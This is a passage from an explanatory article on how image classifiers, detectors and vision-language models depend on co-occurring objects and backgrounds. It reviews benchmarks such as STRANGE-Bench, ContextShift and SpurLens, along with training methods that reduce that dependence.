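The hand also raises a problem that monitors and televisions mostly don't. It often covers part of the notebook, so removing it from a picture means inventing the page underneath. The edited picture then shows more of the notebook than the original, which can raise the model's score while the hand's absence lowers it. The test would then make the dependence look smaller than it is. Photographs in which the hand lies beside the notebook avoid this problem. A tripod at least avoids the need to invent the page, because the same scene can be photographed with and without the hand.

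### Pasting and generating

Pasting a cut-out notebook next to a toaster creates the intended pair of objects, but probably also a hard edge, the wrong lighting and no shadow. Pasting the same notebook next to a pen as well makes the comparison fairer, because both pictures then have the same faults. A program can also keep the object and redraw everything else. *Concept Regions Matter* used this method to change backgrounds, and 41 people gave the results an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object. That rating does not measure whether the new surroundings look natural to a classifier.

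Image generators have also learned which things go together. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object from a randomly chosen category. They used Stable Diffusion, and report that stronger generators such as Flux and Qwen Image tend to produce objects that suit the scene and are worse at producing the out-of-place objects that this test needs most.

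Yang and colleagues kept an image only if an object detector could find the new object in it. When they compared the detector with people on 1,000 images, it was right about 94% of the objects it accepted, but it rejected about a third of the objects that people judged successful. If detectors miss out-of-place objects more often than others, this filter removes the images on which a context-dependent model would do worst.

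Generating the whole scene avoids pasted edges but needs even more checking. Gairola and colleagues checked their rendered scenes for missing and unrequested objects and kept only 44.6% of them. They also had people confirm that the objects were still recognisable.

### Finding real photographs

Real photographs that show the context without the object avoid the faults that editing can introduce. The best-known collection is Spurious ImageNet, from *Spurious Features Everywhere*. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing, for example, bird feeders without hummingbirds or graffiti without freight cars. The researchers ranked about 9 million web photographs by how strongly they activated each feature inside a network, and took candidates from the top. Two people had to agree that each chosen photograph showed the feature without the class object.

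For hummingbirds and feeders, a classifier's score is the probability that it gives a higher "hummingbird" output to a randomly chosen ordinary test photograph of a hummingbird than to a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier that ignored feeders would score close to 1. The ResNet-50 used to find the 100 features averaged 0.63 across them. A vision transformer trained on the standard ImageNet classes averaged 0.85, and one first trained on a larger set of about 21,000 classes averaged 0.92. The larger set has separate classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which may partly explain the higher score.

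The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified it. The set is therefore difficult by design, and these figures do not measure how often feeders mislead classifiers in general. The set is better for comparing models, though the comparison is unfair to the four used to select the photographs.

The score can also miss a harmful dependence. Model B gives 0.95 to a notebook with a hand and 0.80 to a hand alone. If all its scores followed this pattern, every notebook photograph would rank above every photograph of a hand alone, and Model B would get a perfect score of 1 while still labelling each bare hand "notebook". The set also contains no photographs of notebooks in unusual surroundings, so it cannot show whether Model B misses them.

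In real photographs, notebooks shown without hands are more often closed, stacked or wrapped in plastic than notebooks shown with them. Edited pictures control for these differences, and real ones avoid the faults of editing, so there is good reason to use both. *ContextShift* (2026) does this by checking its results from edited scenes on unmodified photographs.

### The Keyhole Aperture Probe

Meivar and Avidan call their test with grey surroundings the Keyhole Aperture Probe. They published it in November 2026 and designed it so that nothing changes except the surroundings. For a photograph of a notebook, it would work as follows:

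1. Take the exact outline of the notebook and paint everything outside it grey.
2. Run the picture through the network, which returns a grid of features, one set for each small region.
3. Average the features over the regions inside the outline, and ignore the rest of the grid.
4. Search their database of objects in natural surroundings for the one with the most similar average, and check whether it is a notebook too.
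5. Repeat with a wider opening that shows 5, 10, 15, 30 or 50 pixels around the notebook, and finally with the full photograph.

The average in step 3 always covers the same regions, however wide the opening. The notebook's own pixels, the database and the correct answer also stay the same. Any difference between two openings must therefore come from the pixels outside the notebook. Meivar and Avidan summarise each network with one number:

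share kept = accuracy with only the object visible ÷ accuracy with the full photograph

For the network that kept the most, this was 59.3 ÷ 88.2, or 67%. The table shows five of the ten networks, including those that kept the most and the least, with the share each kept for the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the objects. All figures are percentages, and the last row averages all ten networks.

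| Network | Accuracy, object only | Accuracy, full photograph | Share kept | Small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G/14 | 59.3 | 88.2 | 67 | 30 | 67 | 98 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 45.0 | 68.2 | 66 | 24 | 61 | 92 |
| ViT-L | 44.2 | 75.1 | 59 | 22 | 49 | 90 |
| SigLIP2-L | 40.7 | 81.2 | 50 | 18 | 37 | 84 |
| EVA-02-MIM | 18.5 | 66.3 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 54 |
| Average of ten | 37.1 | 70.1 | 52 | 20 | 42 | 80 |

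The share of its accuracy that a network keeps when the context changes can make a weak network look better than it is. One network kept 57%, but it had found the right category only 24.1% of the time with the full photograph, so the share needs to be read alongside the accuracy.

Showing a five-pixel ring of context around the object barely helped. With the ring, 984 searches went wrong, compared with 987 without it. Accuracy returned gradually as the visible area widened, and no network recovered fully until most of the scene was visible.

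The result doesn't seem to depend on the transformer design, which lets every region of an image influence every other. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that passes information only between neighbouring regions at each step, kept 66%, though after many steps its features also draw on most of the picture. In a closer comparison of two smaller networks with the same training data and image size, the convolutional one kept 56% and the transformer 49%.

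Of these results, the effect of object size is the most relevant to the hand and the notebook. Without the surroundings, Zhang and colleagues' volunteers kept about 21% of their accuracy for the smallest objects and 91% for the largest, close to the networks' averages of 20% and 80%. The tasks and size groups differ, so the match is partly luck. Still, a network that relies on the surroundings mainly when the object is small behaves roughly as the favourable reading predicts.

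Meivar and Avidan state that the probe measures how much a network depends on context, not whether that dependence is spurious. In searches for a category, some of the accuracy is lost because the context was useful evidence. They therefore repeated the test with searches for one particular object, such as the same mug in another photograph, where the usual surroundings of mugs should matter less. The ten networks kept between 20% and 98% of their accuracy and ranked in nearly the same order as before.

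### How the blank fill enters the result

The grey paint lies outside the outline, and the probe never averages the features there. The paint still affects the result because the network mixes information from outside the outline into the features inside it.

In failed searches, the features ended up closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of the object's own category. With DINOv2-G/14, similarity to the object's own category fell from 0.65 to 0.29, while similarity to objects on plain backgrounds fell only from 0.40 to 0.31. A third of all failed searches returned a kite, which COCO photographs usually show against an empty sky. The features in effect encoded "an object on a plain background", which accurately describes the picture the network received.

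The choice of fill also changes the figures. The table shows the share kept by the two networks most sensitive to this choice. The blurred fill keeps the rough layout of the scene, while the shuffled fill keeps its exact colours but scrambles their positions.

| Fill outside the object | DINOv2-G/14 | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 67% | 60% |
| Blurred surroundings | 76% | 72% |
| Shuffled pixels | 63% | 55% |

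The gain from blurring disappears with shuffling, so these networks were still using the scene visible through the blur. None of the three figures is the true accuracy for the object alone, because every fill is a context of some kind. The order of the ten networks stayed much the same with each fill, and also when Meivar and Avidan replaced the search with a trained classifier, which kept between 32% and 66% of its accuracy. They also pasted objects into random real scenes, with no artificial fill. Accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey. A random scene can mislead a network, though, so this test doesn't measure accuracy for the object alone either.

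In any masking test, a comparison between models is more trustworthy than a single figure. To learn about one model, a tester needs a control. Suppose that painting the hand grey lowers Model A's score from 0.95 to 0.75, and painting an equally large patch of bare desk, equally close to the notebook, lowers it to 0.77. Then only about 0.02 of the fall is due to the hand. If the same two changes lower Model B's score to 0.30 and 0.77, the hand accounts for about 0.47. The subtraction is rough, because the effect of adding a mask and the effect of hiding the hand may not simply add up, but it keeps the tester from attributing the whole fall to the loss of the hand.

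### Changing features inside the network

A tester can also change the activity inside the network instead of the photograph. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes activation patching as replacing part of a network's activity at some layer with activity from another run. For example, a tester could run the network on the photograph that shows only the notebook, insert the activity that a hand in another photograph produced, and see whether the "notebook" score rises.

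Another method switches off a feature inside the model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in an aircraft classifier. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into separate features, sets one to zero, then rebuilds the activity from the features and runs the rest of the network on it. One control switches off a random feature instead. The other splits and rebuilds the activity without switching anything off, since rebuilding alone distorts it a little.

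Such experiments can show that a feature contributes to the answer, but they are less good at showing that it represents the hand. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the image region where a feature is active is often not what activates it, because transformers mix information from the whole image. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. A feature that is active over the fingers might also depend on the page under them, and switching it off would then remove some of the evidence for the notebook itself.

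The altered activity may also be a pattern that no photograph would produce, just as no camera would produce a half-black photograph. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that this is common with both patching and sparse autoencoders, although it is sometimes harmless. It also describes a case where patching changes the answer through a normally dormant pathway, so the experiment seems to succeed but shows nothing about how the network usually works. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

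Even a flawless experiment of this kind locates information inside the network, whereas the four-image test measures the model's behaviour. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes most patching studies as testing whether restoring or transplanting a component brings back a certain behaviour. Switching off a hand feature could lower both Model A's and Model B's scores, since both use the hand, but someone choosing a model for a warehouse needs to know which one still recognises a notebook on a shelf. A network may also have several features that respond to hands, so that switching off one changes little while removing the real hand changes a lot. Internal experiments are most useful after the photographs have revealed a harmful dependence, when a developer wants to know which part of the network to repair.

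## What the tests show about recent models

The four photographs of a desk test only one pair of objects. To find out how much current models depend on context in general, researchers have run similar tests on thousands of scenes, changing either the neighbouring objects or the background. One of the broadest, STRANGE-Bench, came out in November 2026. Gairola and colleagues used it to measure the typicality gap, a model's score on objects among their usual neighbours minus its score on the same kinds of object among unusual ones.

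### How STRANGE-Bench ranks pairs of objects

Gairola and colleagues score every pair of COCO categories with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI = log [p(a and b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a and b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a and b) is the share that contain both objects. The part in square brackets compares that second share with chance, as in the earlier example, where hands and notebooks appeared together in 8% of photographs, four times as often as expected. Their NPMI is log 4 ÷ −log 0.08, or 0.55. If they appeared together in 1% of photographs, half as often as expected, their NPMI would be −0.15.

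Dividing by −log p(a and b) makes rare and common objects comparable. Two objects that always appear together do so twice as often as chance predicts if each is in half of all photographs, and a thousand times as often if each is in one photograph in a thousand. Both pairs get an NPMI of 1, the maximum. A pair that appears together as often as chance predicts gets 0, and the minimum is −1. NPMI also ranks pairs much as people do. Five people rated how often the objects in 200 pairs occur in the same scene, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI.

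Among the objects that appear with a target category at least occasionally, the 20% with the highest NPMI count as typical partners and the 20% with the lowest count as atypical. A photograph of the target goes in the typical set if it shows at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, and in the atypical set if it shows at least one atypical partner and no typical ones.

### The gap on real photographs

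Every model in the table did worse on the atypical photographs.

| Model | What it is | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO with a Swin-L network | Detector with a fixed list of categories | 5.4 |
| Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 | The same detector with a smaller network | 9.5 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector that takes category names as text | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | Network trained without labels, plus a simple classifier | 8.6 |
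| CLIP | Model that matches images with text | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | A version of CLIP trained on more data | 11.0 |

The scores behind these gaps measure different things for different types of model, so comparing one Co-DINO model with another, or CLIP with OpenCLIP, is safer than ranking the whole list.

Part of the gap may come from harder photographs, as with the tennis rackets photographed without people. The sets are also small, with 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs across 64 categories. Of those categories, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs.

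Two of Gairola and colleagues' checks suggest that the exact figures are sensitive to how partners are chosen. When they chose typical and atypical partners using a different collection, Objects365, the gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the model and how it was trained. When they required more extreme partners, using the top and bottom tenths instead of fifths, the gap for a Co-DINO with standard training fell from 9.2 points to 4.9. If atypical partners were the only cause, the gap should have widened instead. Some gap remained in every version of both checks, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

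### Scenes that photographs don't provide

Almost half of all possible pairs of COCO categories never appear together in the 5,000 photographs that COCO sets aside for testing. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated scenes to order:

1. They chose a target and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical of the target and of each other.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, planned where most of the objects should go and wrote a caption describing the scene.
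3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the scene, up to three times, until the program SAM3 could find every requested object.
4. Grounding DINO looked for duplicates and for objects that nobody had requested, and the researchers discarded the scenes where it found any.
5. SAM3 and another detector, OWLv2, searched again. If they agreed on an extra object, its area did not count towards the score. If the scene was atypical and the extra object was a usual companion of something in it, the researchers dropped the whole scene.

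This left 5,523 scenes. Typical and atypical scenes with the same number of partners contain objects of nearly the same size in nearly the same positions, which removes one of the differences found in real photographs. The table gives three models' scores out of 100.

| Partners | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, atypical | Co-DINO, typical | Co-DINO, atypical | Grounding DINO, typical | Grounding DINO, atypical |
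|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the background differs) | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 90.9 | 87.2 |

Gairola and colleagues trained this DINOv3 further on COCO, and the Co-DINO uses a ResNet-50. An unusual background alone did not lower DINOv3's score, but four unusual neighbouring objects nearly halved it. The two detectors' scores fell far less.

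One likely reason is the difference in training labels. The detectors were trained on boxes drawn around each object, while DINOv3's further training used only a list of the categories in each photograph, which did less to teach it to separate an object from its neighbours. The scoring also contributes, because an object counts as recognised by DINOv3 only if its score reaches 0.5. A toaster that falls from 0.95 to 0.45 therefore counts as missed. The detectors' measure has no such fixed cut-off. Grounding DINO's results probably also overstate its performance, because the researchers had already used it to discard scenes in which it detected something extra.

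LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, had smaller gaps that did not grow with the number of partners. Gairola and colleagues asked it to list the objects in each image and matched its words to COCO categories, which gives only a rough estimate of which objects it recognised.

### People and models on the same scenes

Image generators may simply draw unusual combinations badly. To check this, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes with a single object in a natural setting and 100 from a "never" group, whose objects do not appear together in any COCO training photograph. (Categories such as "person" appear with almost everything, so their scenes use the objects that appear with them least often.) People listed every object they could identify, and the researchers counted how often they named the target.

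| | Single object | "Never" scenes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 |
| DINOv3 with standard training | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 |
| DINOv3 trained with pasted-in objects | 100.0% | 96.0% | −4.0 |

The people's figures come from only three volunteers, who saw an earlier version of the scenes that had passed fewer checks. Even so, the result is hard to explain by bad drawing, which should have affected the people and both versions of DINOv3. (With Gairola and colleagues' own training method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, the loss was 3 points.)

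People named these targets 97% of the time, so the targets were clearly visible and context should hardly have mattered. DINOv3 still missed a third of them, much as Model B missed a clear notebook with no hand beside it. This is the study's strongest evidence that reliance on co-occurring objects is a dangerous dependence. The 0.5 cut-off applies here too, so some of the missed objects may still have scored fairly high.

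A model could also rely on how two objects are usually arranged, such as a hand on top of a page. Gairola and colleagues looked for this in pairs that nearly always have the same layout in COCO, like a rider above a horse. Their generated scenes don't follow these layouts, so a model that relied on them should have done worse on these pairs. They found weak correlations in opposite directions in the final scenes and the earlier version, neither distinguishable from zero. With only 86 pairs in the final test, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

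### Whether larger models and more data help

Gairola and colleagues compared models of similar size on the generated scenes and found larger gaps in those trained on larger, more varied image sets. Averaged over zero to four partners, the gap was 10.8 points for CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which trained on about 2 billion. The gap also grew across three generations of DINO, from 19.3 for the first, trained on ImageNet, to 21.5 for the second, trained on 142 million images, and 23.9 for the third, trained on 1.7 billion.

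Larger networks trained on the same data had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 16.5 for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, although nearly all of the improvement came before the largest size. For DINOv3, it fell from 28.1 to 19.8.

The finding about model size is more convincing than the one about data, because the size comparisons keep the training data fixed. The three DINO generations differ in training method as well as data, and OpenCLIP's images came from a different collection from CLIP's. The results do show that more images alone are not enough. The account of training also predicts this, since a larger collection gathered in the same way still contains very few toasters beside giraffes.

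### Missing the object or doubting it

A detector returns boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, and its user normally ignores boxes that score below a threshold. If the detector misses a notebook, it may have drawn a box around the notebook with too low a score, or drawn no box there. Lowering the threshold helps only in the first case.

*ContextShift*, from June 2026, separates the two for five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Its main experiment replaced the background in 1,079 COCO photographs, each with one labelled object, using scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. NPMI again measured the fit, this time between object and place. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden. The experiment changed backgrounds rather than neighbouring objects, so it is closer to moving the notebook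 from a desk to a beach than to removing the hand.

The detectors missed 90% (Deformable DETR) to 227% (Faster R-CNN) more objects than they did in the original photographs. These increases are relative to each detector's original number of misses, so a detector that rarely missed anything could show a large increase and still find most objects. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, but the researchers had chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects, which left the detectors less to mistake for something else.

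The researchers separated the two kinds of miss by checking whether any box, regardless of confidence, overlapped the object by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the average changes from the original photographs.

| Fit between object and background | Objects with a matching box | Confidence where a box remained |
|---|---|---|
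| Worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

When detectors lost an object, they mostly stopped drawing a box around it, and their confidence in the remaining boxes barely changed. This comparison somewhat understates the loss of confidence because it excludes the objects whose boxes disappeared, which may well have had the lowest confidence scores to begin with. But accepting less confident boxes recovered only some of the missed objects, which supports the main conclusion.

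The bottom row of the table is surprising, because a well-suited background should help. *ContextShift* found a weaker version of the same pattern in 4,952 unaltered COCO photographs. Detectors did best on objects that appeared in that kind of scene about as often as chance would predict. Compared with those, they missed 29% to 66% more of the objects that fitted the scene worst and 8% to 23% more of the ones that fitted best. The researchers suggest that a familiar scene makes detectors expect particular lighting, sizes and positions, and that they do worse when an object meets only some of these expectations. For the unaltered photographs, the explanation may simply be crowding. Places with many typical objects, such as kitchens, tend to be crowded, and small, partly hidden objects are hard to find in any setting.

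### How recognition falls with distance

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, published in November, also changed backgrounds but measured the mismatch differently. Each ImageNet class has its own list of weights in the last layer of a classifier, and classes that look alike or belong together tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of their weights

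Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. Each background takes the class of the object removed from it, so a yard without its hen is still classed as a hen, close to other birds and far from a television.

They pasted cut-out objects from up to 918 classes onto 260 such backgrounds to make 953,862 pictures, then tested 35 models from the ViT, DeiT, BEiT, ResNet, Inception, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and CLIP families. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds, with an average loss of 14.5. After adjusting for the size and position of each object, and for some cut-outs and backgrounds making recognition harder than others, the average loss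 was still 9.9 points.

With the object removed, six representative models still identified its class from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. A background from a distant class therefore gives a model evidence for a wrong answer and removes evidence for the right one.

On a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance. Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often helped it. Bersch and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that human settings vary more and so create weaker expectations. If so, human settings may be less risky as context than natural ones.

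The steady fall seems to conflict with *ContextShift*, where detectors did best at a moderate fit, but the two studies measure fit differently. Bersch and colleagues found that the curve's shape was quite different when they instead ranked the same classes by a dictionary's taxonomy or by the similarity of their names in CLIP. Both studies found the worst results at the greatest mismatch, but I would not draw conclusions from the shape of the curves between the extremes.

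Bersch and colleagues then used the last layer of one of the models, ViT-B/16, to read off which class it assigned to each small patch of the picture. Most of the extra errors at greater distances were pictures in which few patches were assigned to the object's class, which resembles the missing boxes in *ContextShift*. This does not prove that the network had lost the object's features, because a retrained last layer might find more. In another group of errors, many patches were assigned to the right class, but the model still gave a wrong answer. The right class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, so the model had recognised the object, but other evidence outweighed it.

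### Reports of objects that are not there

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can ask them directly whether an object is present. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SpurLens. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, and OWLv2 ranked photographs by how clearly each of those things was visible. The researchers took the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asked the model three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the object. They did this for photographs with and without the object, so the design is a large-scale version of the four-photograph test. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, averaged over categories.

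| Model | Object and companion | Object, no companion | Companion, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.5% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 94.8% | 82.0% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.3% | 81.5% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 69.7% | 9.8% | 1.1% |

All four models missed more objects when the companion was absent, and they reported absent objects five to nine times as often when the companion was in view. LLaVA was most likely to report an absent bird when the companion in view was a feeder, the same object that led ImageNet classifiers to predict hummingbirds.

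These averages describe each object's worst companion, not a typical one, because Hosseini and colleagues kept whichever candidate produced the largest difference. Picking the largest also exaggerates the difference, since some differences are large by luck. But their rankings consistently produced larger differences than the best of several random rankings, so luck does not fully explain them.

Some of the reports counted as false may also have been correct. Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's photographs often contain them without a label. If objects in other categories are also unlabelled, though less often, the test would have counted a correct report of an unlabelled cup on a kitchen table as false.

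In a further test on the three open models, they deleted the patches covering the object before the image reached the network. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 33.6% of COCO photographs with the companion and 14.9% of those without it. The gap in the image keeps the object's outline, which may be why both figures are much higher than in the table. Qwen2-VL also said "yes" for 5.5% of completely black images, which a companion cannot explain.

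The dependence seems to begin in the part of the model that processes the image. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that part's output, with no language model involved, and the classifiers lost about 6 points when the co-occurring objects were absent. Qwen2-VL lost 5.9 points on the same dataset.

GPT-4o-mini was the only closed commercial model in the study, and the researchers used it in March 2025. Its results don't show whether newer commercial models depend on co-occurring objects less, or in different ways. Finding out would require running the same test on them.

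### What one object tells a model about its scene

The hand is useful evidence only if a model's associations match the world. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* tests these associations by showing a model one object from a photograph, with everything else replaced by grey, and asking where the photograph was taken. The test covered LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B and used 2,392 pairs of objects and scenes, with eight possible answers such as "kitchen" or "coast".

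Given only an object, LLaVA chose the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, against 12.5% for guessing. Many of the wrong answers were other scenes in which the object appears, and counting those as correct raises both models' accuracy to about 85%. Both did best with objects found mostly in one kind of scene, as people did in earlier research. In this respect, the favourable reading is right that the models have learned which objects belong in which scenes.

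The same study also tested how accurately the models named the object. The surroundings helped InternVL, which was right 91% of the time with the full scene and 76% with the object alone. They apparently hindered LLaVA, which was right 62% of the time with the full scene and 71% with the object alone.

InternVL's gain comes partly from the test's design. Each of the seven wrong options was typical of a different kind of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could often pick the right object without looking at it. This makes LLaVA's loss more striking, because the scene should have made its task easier.

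Removing the scene is a different test from replacing it with an unsuitable one. The study cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that unexpected scenes consistently made vision-language models worse at recognising objects. Using real photographs, Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

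### Objects that predict actions

Objects can also serve as context for recognising actions. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, a paper by Ahn, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, concerns models that name an action together with the object involved, including combinations missing from their training data. Gairola and colleagues list it among recent studies of context bias in modern models. The paper addresses a shortcut in which a model infers the action from the object instead of from the movement. For example, a model that had mostly seen people write in notebooks might answer "writing" when someone tears out a page.

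## Keeping context while reducing dependence on it

A program that ignores hands cannot be misled by them, but it also gets no help from them when a notebook is hard to see. With the earlier invented numbers, if every photograph shows a blurred page and a hand, a program that ignores the hand always outputs "no" and is wrong about 69% of the time, while one that uses the hand always outputs "yes" and is wrong about 31% of the time. In the café, where hands are equally common with and without notebooks, the program that ignores the hand is wrong about 31% of the time and the one that uses it is wrong about 69% of the time.

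Weakening the hand's influence everywhere therefore replaces one kind of error with another. A better remedy would weaken it only when the notebook is clearly visible, or only where hands have stopped predicting notebooks. Researchers have tried changing the training data, the features and the way a model reaches its final answer. Some of these remedies work only if someone already knows that the model relies too much on hands.

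### Pasting unlikely companions into training photographs

Developers often cut objects out of some training photographs and paste them into others to add variety. They usually choose what to paste without considering what the photograph already shows. Gairola and colleagues changed that choice with a method called Anchor-Atypicality Sampling. It takes the category of the largest labelled object in the photograph as the anchor, a, and picks a category to paste, j, with this probability:

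P(j given a) ∝ π(j) × e^(β × A(a, j))

A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) ÷ 2

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and π(j) is the same for every category. A is the pair's atypicality, which is 0 for objects that always appear together and 1 for objects that never do. β controls how strongly the method favours unusual pairs, and Gairola and colleagues set it to 3.5. In the earlier example, hands and notebooks had an NPMI of 0.55, which gives an atypicality of 0.22 and a weight of 2.2. A giraffe, which never appears with notebooks, would have a weight of 33, so the program would paste giraffes into notebook photographs about 15 times as often as hands.

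Gairola and colleagues took a model already trained with ordinary pasting and trained it further with the new sampling, adding a small number of generated scenes of unusual combinations. They then averaged the new model's weights with those of the model they had started from. The table shows the results for DINOv3, with the typicality gap in points.

| Training | Score on all photographs | Score with unusual neighbours | Gap on photographs | Gap on generated scenes |
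|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Pasting real objects | 81.6 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| The same, with the new sampling | 81.7 | 75.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Pasting real and generated objects | 82.1 | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| The same, with the new sampling | 82.5 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

From the first row to the last, the gap shrinks by 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 points on generated scenes. Ordinary pasting without the new sampling accounts for nearly all of this, shrinking the gaps by 1.4 and 22.9 points. Preferring unusual companions makes a clear difference to the gap only on generated scenes, and only when the pasted objects are all real.

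The two reductions differ partly because the gap on photographs started at only 5.5 points. Pasting also does little to reduce any part of that gap caused by the unusual photographs being harder in other ways. The generated scenes resemble pasted pictures, since both combine whole, clearly visible objects whether or not they belong together.

The extra training scenes came from the same generator as the benchmark, which could have made the benchmark easier. Ordinary pasting did not use those scenes, so the shared generator cannot explain most of the improvement. Even so, the 1.6 points are the better guide to what a developer could expect on real photographs.

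A method can narrow the gap between a detector's scores with usual and unusual neighbours by lowering both scores. For the Co-DINO detector, a method that stitches several photographs together reduced the gap from 9.2 points to 6.4, but the score fell by 7.1 points with usual neighbours and 4.3 with unusual ones. Pasting real objects with the new sampling left a gap of 8.5 points but raised both scores.

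Users of this method don't have to suspect hands beforehand, but they do need labels for the objects whose co-occurrence it measures. If hands have no label, the program cannot calculate their NPMI with notebooks. It could still help by pasting notebooks into photographs of giraffes, few of which show hands. DINOv3's score with usual neighbours rose slightly, from 79.8 to 80.6, so the training did not reduce its performance in ordinary scenes. But the tests did not blur the objects, so they did not measure whether the model still uses a hand to recognise an unclear notebook.

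### Splitting the features

An older method, from Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, aimed to recognise objects without their usual companions and lose nothing when the companions were present. It starts by finding the pairs of categories that need attention:

bias = average score for the object with its companion ÷ average score without it

For the notebook and the hand in the four-image test, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1, for Model A and 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, for Model B. Singh and colleagues calculated it for categories that often appear together in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, and kept the 20 most biased pairs, including skis and people.

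They then divided the features entering the network's last layer into two halves. For a training photograph of skis without a person, they replaced the second half with its recent average and blocked learning through it, so the network had to recognise the skis from the first half. For every other photograph, the network learned through both halves. The finished model always uses both halves.

Skis appear with a person in 2,180 training photographs and without one in only 29. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the 29 more weight in the loss, using the square root of the ratio between the two counts (about 8.7).

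In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), Kim, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method from scratch because the original code was not public. The table compares their results with the original ones. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Original, no companion | Original, with companion | Replication, no companion | Replication, with companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
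| Standard training | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Splitting the features | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |
| Ten times the weight for objects without their companion | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Removing photographs that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |

Splitting the features improved recognition by about 4 points in both studies when the companion was absent and barely reduced it when the companion was present. The simpler methods gained at least about as much when the companion was absent but lost at least 5 points when it was present. Discarding the photographs that show both objects effectively trains the model to do without context, and the loss shows how much information those photographs contained.

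The difference between 24.5 and 66.2 overstates how much standard training depends on co-occurring objects, because average precision falls when the target is rarer, even if the classifier gives it the same scores. For skis, Kim and colleagues report that the test set has 984 photographs with a person and only 9 without, and both groups are compared with the same 39,511 photographs that show no skis. Comparisons between methods in the same column do not have this problem.

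The replication also showed that the gain depended on using both the split features and the extra weight. On objects without their companions, splitting the features alone scored 23.6, slightly below standard training, and the extra weight alone scored 24.0. The method also worked on clothing attributes and on photographs of odd combinations, such as a cat on a skateboard. On a dataset of animal attributes, however, it gained 1.4 points in the original study but lost 0.3 in the replication.

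This method requires much more knowledge of the problem than pasting does. The program can identify which labelled co-occurring object matters most, but hands must be labelled, and the collection must include some images of notebooks without hands. A tagging program could supply the missing labels, but it would make some mistakes.

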